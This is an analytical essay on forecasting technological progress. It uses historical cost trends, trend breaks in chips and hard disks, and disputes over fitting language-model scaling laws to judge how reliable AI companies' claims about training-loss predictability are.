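K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

With K = 0.15, θ = 0.63, m = 33 and τ = 17, the variance is 1.07 and the standard deviation is 1.03. There is about a 5% chance that the price doesn't fall at all, which would require its log to end up 1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations, above the central forecast. Without autocorrelation, the chance would be only about 1%. The 95% range for 2030 is $0.02 to $1.13, which is very wide for a technology with a reputation for steadiness.

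The same calculation for 2025 gives a central forecast of $0.25 in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range of $0.05 to $1.23. The dollar has lost about a quarter of its value to inflation since 2013. Scoring the forecast requires choosing a price, because prices vary by module and market. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) combines three sources into one series and uses European prices from 2010 onward. The table uses two European averages from Dardour and colleagues and a Chinese export benchmark from pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar cell prices extend four-week slide as rebate concerns ease* (2025).

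| Module price in 2025 | Dollars per watt | In 2013 dollars | Forecast chance of a price this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, bifacial | 0.27 | 0.20 | 39% |
| Europe, high-efficiency | 0.15 | 0.11 | 16% |
| China, export benchmark (November) | 0.088 | 0.065 | 5% |

All three prices are inside the 95% range and below the central forecast. The forecast did well, although prices were likely to fall within so wide a range. No price fall by 2030 now looks extremely unlikely, since the European high-efficiency price would have to rise more than sevenfold in five years. But a single outcome can't show that 5% was the right probability.

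Some of the fall also came from oversupply rather than technological progress. According to Dardour and colleagues, Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories and often sold modules close to or below cost. The Chinese benchmark price then rose more than 30% in about five weeks, to $0.115 in January 2026, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026). On a log scale, that rise is nearly twice the noise Farmer and Lafond expected in a whole year. The benchmark was still $0.108 in late August, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices rise on upstream cost pressure* (2026), so most of the increase had lasted.

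Nagy and colleagues had forecast the cost of solar electricity, which is closer to what customers want than the cost of modules. Their trend for home systems fell from 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 to 2 cents in 2030, which implies about 3.5 cents in 2025. They put the cost at large plants at about two-thirds of that, or 2.3 cents. The actual average for large plants in 2025 was 4.4 cents, or perhaps 3 cents after adjusting for inflation since the forecast. Solar electricity therefore probably cost somewhat more than forecast, even though modules cost less than their central forecast. Modules and inverters now make up only about 35% of the cost of installing a large plant, and the rest has not fallen as fast. An AI forecaster who relies on training loss could make a similar mistake, because the loss may improve as predicted while something else holds back the useful ability.

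### Speed, noise and long horizons

Technologies that improve faster are also noisier. Across their 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that yearly noise was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement:

| Technology | Drift | Yearly noise |
|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 |

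They know of no reason to have expected this. Perhaps faster progress amplifies fluctuations, or perhaps investors accept more risk for faster progress. The fit is close, but for the fastest-improving technologies it depends on very few cases. Only transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing had drifts steeper than −0.12, and transistors fluctuated much less than the line predicts.

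For AI, the closest measure to a unit cost is the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. On the middle estimate of algorithmic progress given earlier, it falls threefold a year. That is a drift of −1.10, faster than for any of the 53 technologies. At that drift, the line above gives a yearly noise of 0.86, and a second line that Farmer and Lafond fitted on logarithmic axes gives 0.54. The typical error of a two-year forecast from five yearly changes is 2.4 times the noise, which is a factor of 3.6 even with the lower figure. The central forecast is a ninefold fall in the compute needed, but a 2.5-fold or 32-fold fall wouldn't be very surprising.

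That range is a starting point. If several years of AI data show less noise, the forecaster should use the measured noise instead. A company that claims far more precision than the range implies should be able to point to such data.

Because shocks accumulate, a random walk also treats an unusually good year differently from a trend line. Suppose a model's yearly gains on some measure were 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7 points. A forecaster using a trend line would expect some of the last gain to disappear, while an investor extrapolating from the last year alone would expect another 7. The random walk keeps the whole gain and adds the five-year average of 2.2 points for the next year. Since the estimated noise is 2.7 points a year, the typical error of even a one-year forecast is about 4 points, so another gain of 7 would be only a moderate surprise.

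In Farmer and Lafond's data, forecast errors kept shrinking as the window of past data grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, about as they would if each technology's drift had stayed constant. Allowing for autocorrelation in the forecast, by expecting a good year to continue partly into the next, reduced the errors by only a few percent. Sometimes a technology changes so much that old data no longer apply, but it's usually a mistake to discard them after one surprising year.

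Progress was slightly slower than forecast over long horizons. The data are consistent with no bias for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. There is some evidence of bias beyond that, but it comes from far fewer technologies. I would give this evidence little weight when judging a claim about the next model, and more for a claim about the 2040s.

### Experts against trend models

A company's prediction about its own models is an expert forecast, so the accuracy of past expert forecasts relative to simple trends is relevant. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared surveys of experts' probabilistic cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts made from Wright's law and Moore's law as of various past years. Measured against actual costs in 2019, the trend models' central forecasts were closer,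 and their ranges contained the actual cost more often. For 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', which is worrying because the experts had been less accurate.

Both groups were too pessimistic about almost every technology, whereas Farmer and Lafond found that progress was slightly slower than forecast over long horizons. These results may not conflict, because six technologies from one sector, all scored in the same year, could easily have benefited from the same good luck. Together, the two results suggest that a forecaster should widen the range in both directions before shifting its centre.

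Forecasts of wind power costs show a similar pattern. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* compared a 2020 survey of experts with one from 2015. Costs had fallen far more in those five years than the 2015 group predicted, and the 2020 group expected costs in 2050 to be about half of what the 2015 group had forecast. The experts had mostly adjusted to what had already happened, which a trend model does automatically.

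Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three, and they list vested interests among the possible causes of bias. They still recommend using expert forecasts alongside trends. Experts may know about a new factory or a coming shortage that isn't in the data yet. An AI company may likewise know unpublished results from its training runs.

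Trend models can also fail badly, especially when they extrapolate quantity instead of cost. Farmer and Lafond extended the growth trend of solar energy and found that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels generated 16% of electricity in 2050. The panels installed by the end of 2025 can produce roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of energy consumption, so the trend was much too high. The agency's scenario now looks too low.

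Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and that this extrapolation lacked good error estimates. In AI, the closest thing to production is the amount of compute that companies buy. A forecast that uses a scaling law to predict a date therefore also relies on a trend in compute purchases, which is the kind of trend that failed here.

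### Carrying the ranges over to AI

These error ranges are for unit costs, so they are hard to apply directly to AI capability scores. A cost can keep falling by the same percentage for decades, but a test score stops at 100%, and the size of a point on a capability index is arbitrary. The best solution is to restate the claim as the amount of compute or money needed to reach a fixed score. Even then, what is being measured may change. Farmer and Lafond's data don't adjust for the enormous improvement in television quality over the years. Similarly, a fixed score on an AI test may mean less once developers have trained their models for that kind of test.

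The mix of technologies is also uneven, because researchers included what they could find. About three-quarters of the 53 are chemicals or metals, and many of the chemical series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias, because the data come from published experience curves, and people tend to publish a curve when it looks good. Removing half the technologies at random doesn't correct this bias, because the remaining half has it too.

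A more serious problem is that Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had improved, judging each by its full record, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have done. Nuclear electricity, crude oil and motor gasoline were among the 13 they removed, and someone in 1970 might well have expected nuclear power to get cheaper. The hindcasts therefore leave out some of the worst forecasts that people would have made. AI companies make a similar selection when they publicise the measures that have improved most smoothly.

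There is also an error in the other direction, because the cost data are rough, mix prices with costs and ignore changes in quality. These flaws make the trends look less predictable than they were. Farmer and Lafond expect that better data would shrink the forecast errors. But a forecaster can't tell how much this would offset the missing failures, so I would not narrow the range because of it.

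## How often long technology trends break

The error ranges in the previous section come from technologies that mostly kept improving at a fairly steady rate, so a forecaster also needs to know how often trends break. A trend can break by speeding up or slowing down. The cost of sequencing a human genome began to fall much faster after 2008. Processor clock speeds doubled about every two years in the 1990s but almost stopped rising around 2005.

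### Jumps measured in years of progress

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, studies sudden improvements in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The group started it to help judge whether AI might improve suddenly, and last updated it substantially in 2020.

The researchers measure a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers call jumps of more than 10 years substantial and those of at least 100 years large.

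It lists 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large, in 20 of the 38 trends. Many are doubtful because the earlier trend was too patchy to extend. The researchers therefore called a jump robust only if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past. Fourteen jumps were both large and robust. They came from ten events, since one event can affect several trends, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, goes through them one by one:

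| Event | What jumped | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
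| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The size of a jump depends on the curve the researchers expected. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the warships used for comparison had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date. The ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

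A jump in one measure can also come from steady progress in another. Early aeroplanes got faster every year, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first to cross was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace thinks someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the missile jump in the same way.

Trends in a single product feature, such as the size of ships, jumped most often, with 11 of 16 having a large jump. None of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product serves its purpose, such as the effectiveness of syphilis treatment, had one. This is mildly reassuring for anyone forecasting how useful a product will be, but six trends is a very small sample.

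### The dispute over the base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this share doesn't give the chance for an ordinary technology. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound. Its average chance of such a jump, about 0.1% per trend per year, is also hard to apply because some trends include thousands of years with poor data.

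The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. Sempere judged each one mostly from its Wikipedia article and decided that 19 had a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably didn't. Twelve of the technologies, or 24%, had a big jump. If only a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the rate is 8%. The big jumps came on average 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if it began earlier. Sempere therefore estimated that a technology that has a big jump at some point has about a 1% chance of it each year.

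For AI, Sempere raised the overall chance of a jump to about 30%, with about a 2% chance each year if one is coming, and admitted that this adjustment was not principled. These figures give about a 3% chance of a jump within five years, compared with less than 1% without the adjustment.

A member of the AI Impacts team replied that a third might be too low, because the team had studied eight of the 50 technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. The estimate could also be too high, because some entries, such as robotics, cover many technologies and so have more chances to contain a jump. But Sempere found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow entries. Eight cases are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Sempere calculated that if the true rate were 32%, a sample of eight would include two technologies with jumps about as often as three.

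Another critic rejected the whole exercise, arguing that researchers with enough hindsight and archives can find a smooth curve behind almost anything, and that what matters is whether the people who had to respond were surprised. This is a good objection to classifying past changes as smooth or sudden, but it is weaker against a forecaster who specifies the measure in advance.

The ten-year threshold is a bigger problem for AI. In the same discussion, one participant imagined a secret AI project costing $1 trillion at a time when the largest cost about $100 million. Training compute was already growing so fast that even this ten-thousandfold leap would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, so AI Impacts would not have counted it. A much smaller surprise could ruin a forecast about the next model. These base rates also leave out slowdowns, and two of the best-documented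 slowdowns happened in computing.

### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs each second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion cycles per second. Intel's early forecasts of clock speed were too low. In 1989 the company predicted that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 0.25 GHz. Yu (1996), also at Intel, expected about 0.9 GHz. According to an Intel timeline, the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million transistors and ran at 1.5 GHz.

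In February 2001, Intel's chief technology officer recalled in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) that the company had in 1989 badly underestimated future progress. He predicted that processors would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz in 2010. In a June press release, Intel (2001) promised speeds approaching 20 GHz in about 2007.

The chip industry's joint roadmap, which more than 800 people helped to write, was more cautious. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, gives its figures:

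| Year | Intel's 2001 forecasts | Industry roadmap of 2001 | Intel's fastest desktop chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | | 4.0 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2007 | Almost 20 GHz | 6.7 GHz | Under 4 GHz |
| 2010 | 20 to 30 GHz | 11.5 GHz | Under 4 GHz |
| 2016 | | 28.8 GHz | About 4 GHz |

The roadmap's forecasts were almost exactly right for three years and then far too high. In February 2002 the New York Times published *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (Markoff, 2002). By December 2006 Naffziger, who worked for Intel's main rival, AMD, was telling fellow engineers that the gains "have leveled off" because of limits on power (*High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*, 2006).

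Until then chips had benefited from Dennard scaling, which the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues described in 1974. The power a transistor uses when switching is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. In each new generation, engineers shrank a transistor's length and width to about 0.7 of their old size. This also cut the capacitance to 0.7. If they lowered the voltage to 0.7 and raised the clock speed by a factor of 1/0.7, each transistor used

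0.7 × 0.7² × 1/0.7 = 0.49

times as much power. About twice as many transistors fitted into the same area, so every square millimetre gave off the same heat as before, and the chip ran about 40% faster.

Voltage could not keep falling as quickly because a transistor that switches on at a lower voltage also leaks more current when it is off. Slides by Borkar, another Intel engineer, marked a limit where leakage reached half of a chip's total power. According to Kahng, designers could now lower the voltage only to 0.85 times its previous level with each generation. At that rate, each transistor uses 0.72 times as much power as in the previous generation, but heat per square millimetre rises by 47% per generation, or about sevenfold after five. Chipmakers had to stop raising the clock speed and instead put several processors on one chip.

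### Hard disk density

The number of bits on a square inch of hard disk grew from 2,000 in 1956 to 100 billion about half a century later, according to the Scientific American article *Kryder's Law*. The article named the trend after Mark Kryder, who had been chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate.

In *After Hard Drives*, Kryder and Kim (2009) asked whether any of 13 newer kinds of memory could beat disks on cost per terabyte by 2020. They assumed disk density would keep growing by about 40% a year. In their abstract, they predicted that a small two-disk drive would hold about 40 terabytes and cost about $40. A news report on the study, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), gives the same price but a capacity of more than 14 terabytes. In 2020 such drives held about 2 terabytes, so the forecast was at least seven times too high.

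The trend broke almost as soon as the study came out. Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives* describes decades of 40% growth, followed by single-digit growth since about 2010. The storage engineer David Rosenthal, in DSHR's Blog (2016), also dates the slowdown to 2010, which would mean that the 2011 floods that damaged disk factories in Thailand did not start it. By 2014 storage cost more than seven times what the old trend implied. Fitting 14 terabytes on two small disks would require about 10 terabits per square inch, a density the industry now expects to reach in 2037, according to Shilov's *60TB hard drives arriving in 2028 according to industry roadmap*.

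Kryder and Kim's main conclusion was right, since disks were still the cheapest storage per terabyte in 2020. But they applied the limits in the chip industry's roadmap to most of the newer memories, while they simply extended the trend for disks. According to the news report, flash memory was also expected to reach its technical limits before 2020. Manufacturers got around those limits by stacking memory cells in layers, and flash drives replaced disks in most laptops.

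### Estimating the chance of a break

*The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li and colleagues, 2016) explains how a long exponential trend can break by slowing down or speeding up. It describes the trend as a series of S-curves, one for each technology. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near its limits. The trend stays smooth only if each successor arrives on time and improves at about the same rate. The successor to ordinary disk recording came late, so storage density stalled. In gene sequencing, the successor was much better than expected. The cost of a genome fell from $340,000 in 2008 to $4,200 in 2015. At roughly the old pace, halving every two years, it would have fallen only to about $30,000.

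Long histories of single trends give a rough rate for such changes of pace. By Gelsinger's account, clock speeds rose rapidly at first, flattened in the mid-1980s and picked up again in the 1990s, and they levelled off in the 2000s. According to StorageNewsletter, disk density grew by 50% a year until 1971 and then by around 25% a year for 20 years. Growth later sped up to about 40% and slowed again around 2010. The two histories contain six changes, four of them slowdowns, in about 125 years combined. At that rate, the chance of at least one change is about 21% over five years and 38% over ten.

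Those figures are probably too high for a typical technology, since both trends were included because they broke. But the figures are a better starting point for AI than Sempere's 3% estimate, which covers only enormous upward jumps.

Adding this risk to the error ranges from the previous section would count some breaks twice, because those ranges come from real histories that already include some. Someone in 2000 who extended the doubling of clock speeds for ten years would have forecast 48 GHz for 2010. With ten years of data and the noise typical of a trend that steep, the 95% range would have run from about 3 GHz to more than 800 GHz, so it would have included even this break. The estimate of how often trends break is more useful for deciding how much probability to put near the bottom of the range.

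### When a forecast helps make itself true

Intel forecast transistor counts much more accurately than clock speeds. Its 1989 forecast of 50 million transistors on a processor in 2000 was close to the actual 42 million. Gelsinger predicted a billion for 2010, but a processor that went on sale in 2006 already had 1.7 billion, according to an Intel brochure.

One reason is that the industry planned around the trend. A new generation of chips needs machines, materials and design software from many firms, which must start work years ahead and will lose money if the others aren't ready. The roadmap gave them a common date. Kahng says the industry could not progress without such coordination. Intel (2004) described its aim as new manufacturing technology every two years, "in accordance with Moore's Law". Competition made firms go faster than planned, taking two years per generation when the 1994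 roadmap allowed three.

Planning can't be the whole explanation, because the same roadmap also included clock speeds. Many of the same firms used it, and they wanted faster chips just as much. They could still make transistors smaller by spending more, but no amount of spending could make voltages fall as they had before. Disk makers also had a joint roadmap, and its dates kept slipping. Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" among the roadmap's tensions, and a reader who mistakes a requirement for a prediction will be too confident.

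A forecast is therefore most likely to be self-fulfilling when firms can buy the next step and customers will pay for it. In AI, that describes the amount of training compute much better than any particular ability. If companies believe in scaling laws, they order more chips, and training compute rises as predicted. The reverse can also happen. Muir and colleagues cite Rock's law, that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. If investors stop believing that spending this much will pay off, they stop spending, and the trend ends before it reaches a physical limit.

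### Warning signs

Before both slowdowns, engineers had published the limits that caused them. In the paper that forecast 20 to 30 GHz, Gelsinger also extended existing trends to 2008 and found that chips would use far too much power to be practical. Corcoran (2001) wrote that the most powerful processors could use more than 1,000 watts by 2004 unless designs changed. Gelsinger evidently expected engineers to solve the problem, but gave no probability that they would.

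The warning about disks was just as specific, which made it much more useful than the general remark that no exponential lasts forever. IBM Research's *Trends in Storage Technologies* (2010) explained that after 2013, going beyond one terabit per square inch would require finer patterning than the chip industry could manage. Gardner (2022), in *Has HDD Areal Density Stalled?*, found that drives reached 1.1 terabits per square inch in 2015 and were still at about that level in 2021.

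Splitting a trend into its sources can show that one of them is running out. According to Kahng, clock speeds doubled with each generation because transistors became 1.4 times as fast and designers cut the work done in each clock cycle by a factor of about 1.4. The second source was nearly exhausted, because a cycle must be long enough to do some work. Anyone who knew this could have predicted a large slowdown even without the heat problem.

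Another bad sign is when a successor technology is repeatedly expected within a year and doesn't arrive. Seagate developed drives that heat the disk while writing to it. In 2013 it expected to sell them in 2014, and in 2016 it expected to sell them in 2017, as Rosenthal noted in another post on DSHR's Blog (2016). The Computer History Museum dates their arrival to 2023. They now work well, and Seagate's latest hold up to 44 terabytes, according to *As data grows, Mozaic keeps scaling with it* (Bassani, 2026).

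Changes in what companies report tend to come later. Gardner noticed that disk makers had stopped boasting about record densities, and that Seagate now reported an "average" density instead of the maximum, which the industry had always published. Total capacity was still rising, mainly because manufacturers were fitting more disks into each drive, so a customer who looked only at capacity could easily have missed that density had stalled. By 2022, these changes in reporting could help someone notice the break, but they came much too late to predict it.

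Rising cost is weaker evidence that a trend will break. IBM Research estimated that one route to denser disks would need $10 billion to $20 billion of new factories, which was a good reason to expect delays. But transistor counts kept rising for years after Gelsinger complained in 2001 that chip factories cost well over $2 billion.

Physical limits can be false alarms too. Physicists took the standard theory to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, until the material in the table of jumps superconducted at over 90. Forecasters can allow for false alarms with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that specific warnings about a limit are twice as common before a slowdown as at other times, and that a slowdown within five years had a 15% chance before the warning.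 The warning raises the odds from 15:85 to 30:85, or a probability of about 26%. A second warning usually adds less than the first, because the same physical limit often causes the rising costs, the delays and the changes in reporting.

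## Checking claims about training loss

Companies' claims of predictability are best supported for training loss at a given amount of compute. Researchers have studied it for longer than any other measure of language models, the curves are smooth, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. The best-supported version of the claim is narrow. If a developer keeps the same recipe (the model's design, its training data and its settings) and raises compute by a known factor, the loss will be close to a curve fitted in advance. This is mostly true, but the history of the two best-known curves shows how much can be wrong with a forecast that fits well.

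### Two smooth curves with different advice

Training a language model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A developer with a fixed amount of compute therefore has to choose between a larger model and more data.

OpenAI's 2020 paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the first influential formula for predicting training loss. Its lead author, Kaplan, is now at Anthropic. The researchers trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell in proportion to C^(-0.05), where C is training compute. The formula set no minimum loss. They also found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, while the amount of data grew only as C^0.27. So developers built very large models and trained them on relatively little text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained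 on about 300 billion tokens, roughly one per parameter.

Two years later DeepMind reversed the advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and concluded that size and data should grow about equally, each as C^0.5. The two rules diverge quickly:

| Increase in compute | Model size, 2020 rule | Data, 2020 rule | Model size and data, 2022 rule |
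|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times each |
| 10,000 times | 830 times | 12 times | 100 times each |

They then tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam, against about 60% for Gopher.

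Hoffmann and colleagues attributed OpenAI's error to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a training program makes to the weights. Developers lower it towards the end of a run, which makes the loss drop. The OpenAI team had taken many of its readings from the middle of long runs, before that drop, so it underestimated how well short runs would have done. Later researchers found other causes. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed the error to the OpenAI team's leaving the embeddings out of its parameter counts. The embeddings are the table that converts tokens into numbers, and they can hold half of a small model's weights but very few of a large one's. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the OpenAI result and then, without needing the learning-rate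 explanation, arrived at DeepMind's by correcting the amount of computation counted for the last layer, the length of the warm-up phase and the tuning of the smaller models.

The curve showed none of this because OpenAI's researchers made much the same mistakes at every size, so their points still lay on a straight line. The curve correctly described the results of their training recipe, but a better recipe could reach a lower loss. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats the switch as the one case where the field failed for years to notice a large error in its settings.

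### Problems of fitting

The DeepMind paper had an error of its own. It reached its conclusion in three ways, and one of them was to fit the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

which adds a penalty for a small model and a penalty for little data to the floor E. This method favoured smaller models than the other two did. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, recovered the data points from a chart in the paper and fitted the formula again:

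| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for model size, α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Part of that loss above the floor | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Best model size for Gopher's compute | About 40 billion | About 72 billion |

The refit is consistent with the other two methods and with the model size DeepMind chose. Borgeaud replied that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The published error ranges were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that ranges that tight would need more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

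The two fits differ by less than 2% on Chinchilla's loss but by more than a third on how much improvement was left. So a company can predict its next model's loss accurately and still be badly wrong about the distant future or about how to spend its money. The refit puts Gopher's loss at about 2.00, which a model with the best balance of size and data could have reached with half the compute. That mistake was expensive, but on a chart of loss it would have appeared as a gap of less than 0.03 between Gopher and the best model trainable with the same compute.

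*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling, 45 of which described the trend with a power law. Most left out details needed to reproduce the result. The survey's own experiments showed that conclusions, such as the best ratio of data to parameters, can depend on the choice of equation, training setup, saved checkpoints and fitting method. A forecaster who sees a company's fitted curve should therefore ask for a hindcast, in which the company fits the curve without its largest runs and then reports how far those runs were from the forecast.

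Companies have also moved outside the range of the published fits. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that the leading models are now trained up to 100 times past the Chinchilla optimum. Companies do this because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. But DeepMind's fit must be extrapolated to cover these models, and nobody outside the companies knows how well it holds there.

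### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss histories

The papers above show how loss responds to compute. In late 2026 two companies also published how their own losses had changed over time. OpenAI's series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code. The best-documented points are these:

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
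| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. The differences look tiny. GPT-4o belongs near the top of the table because *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that its loss was roughly the same as o3's.

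Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the loss, meeting in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, so it didn't cause the bend. METR now puts the ratio at four to ten, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

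The trend over time clearly failed here. Someone who extended the old line from the end of 2025 to November 2026 would have expected a fall of about 0.02, but the fitted line fell by about 0.12. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's range would take five or six months at the new rate and around three years at the old one. Forecasters should consider both rates, because the new one has less than a year of data behind it, too little for the error formula from other technologies, which needs more than three yearly changes.

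Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December in response to OpenAI's, also falls. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, the fall seems to have sped up in 2026, though less clearly than at OpenAI. This is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

The levels of the two curves can't be compared, because the companies tested their models on different code and split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token.

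Differences in tokens are fairly easy to correct for, as OpenAI staff quickly replied. Dividing the loss per token by the average number of characters per token gives the loss per character. Suppose one company has a loss of 0.80 with four characters per token, and another has 0.70 with 3.2. The second company's loss is lower per token but higher per character, at 0.219 against 0.200. The same correction applies to slopes. If a company splits a text into 25% more tokens, a given improvement will look 20% smaller per token. This doesn't affect the ratio between a company's own earlier and later slopes, so comparing how sharply each curve bends is sounder than comparing levels or slopes.

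Correcting for the text would require both companies to test their models on the same material, which neither has done.

### One law, two speeds

A bend this sharp looks like evidence that scaling laws have failed, but it's compatible with a law that never changed. In the formula L(C) = E + aC^(-b), going from a loss of L₀ to L₁ requires multiplying effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) by

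((L₀ − E)/(L₁ − E))^(1/b)

The refit of DeepMind's data implies that b is about 0.18 when a developer balances size and data well. OpenAI hasn't published b or E for its code, so take 0.18 for b and try two values for the floor. Starting from a loss of 0.90, the table gives the growth in effective compute that would produce each of METR's slopes over one year:

| Assumed floor E | Fall of 0.022 | Fall of 0.156 |
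|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.4 times | 16 times |
| 0.65 | 1.7 times | 230 times |

With the lower floor, the steep part of the chart is unremarkable, because sixteenfold growth is close to the fifteenfold that mid-range estimates for the industry imply. The flat stretch before it is strange, because OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining would have grown only about 1.4-fold a year. With the higher floor, OpenAI must have done something extraordinary in 2026.

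People who are amazed by the acceleration and people who find it ordinary may simply disagree about E, the loss floor, perhaps without realising it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the difficulties with using loss as a limit.

### What might explain the break

The most ordinary explanation is that delayed work arrived all at once. A user of the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls it the hypothesis to beat. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. According to gw, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements, and then had plenty of spare compute for several larger runs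 in quick succession. The dates fit this account, since gw estimates five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest runs last three or four months.

This account also makes the acceleration look smaller. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 with a loss of 0.876. If the model at 0.76 appeared around September 2026, as gw's dates suggest, OpenAI's best loss fell by about 0.075 a year. That is still more than three times the old rate, but only half the new one. Thezvi reads GPT-5.5 as about level with GPT-4.5, so some of the steep fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI's regular models to the loss its largest model had already reached.

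More training compute is part of gw's explanation, and it could account for most of the improvement. GPT-4.5 had already reached a lower loss than the models near it on the chart because it was larger. Raschka asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would nearly settle the question. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, the improvement came from OpenAI buying more compute, and the rate of further improvement depends on how much it can afford next.

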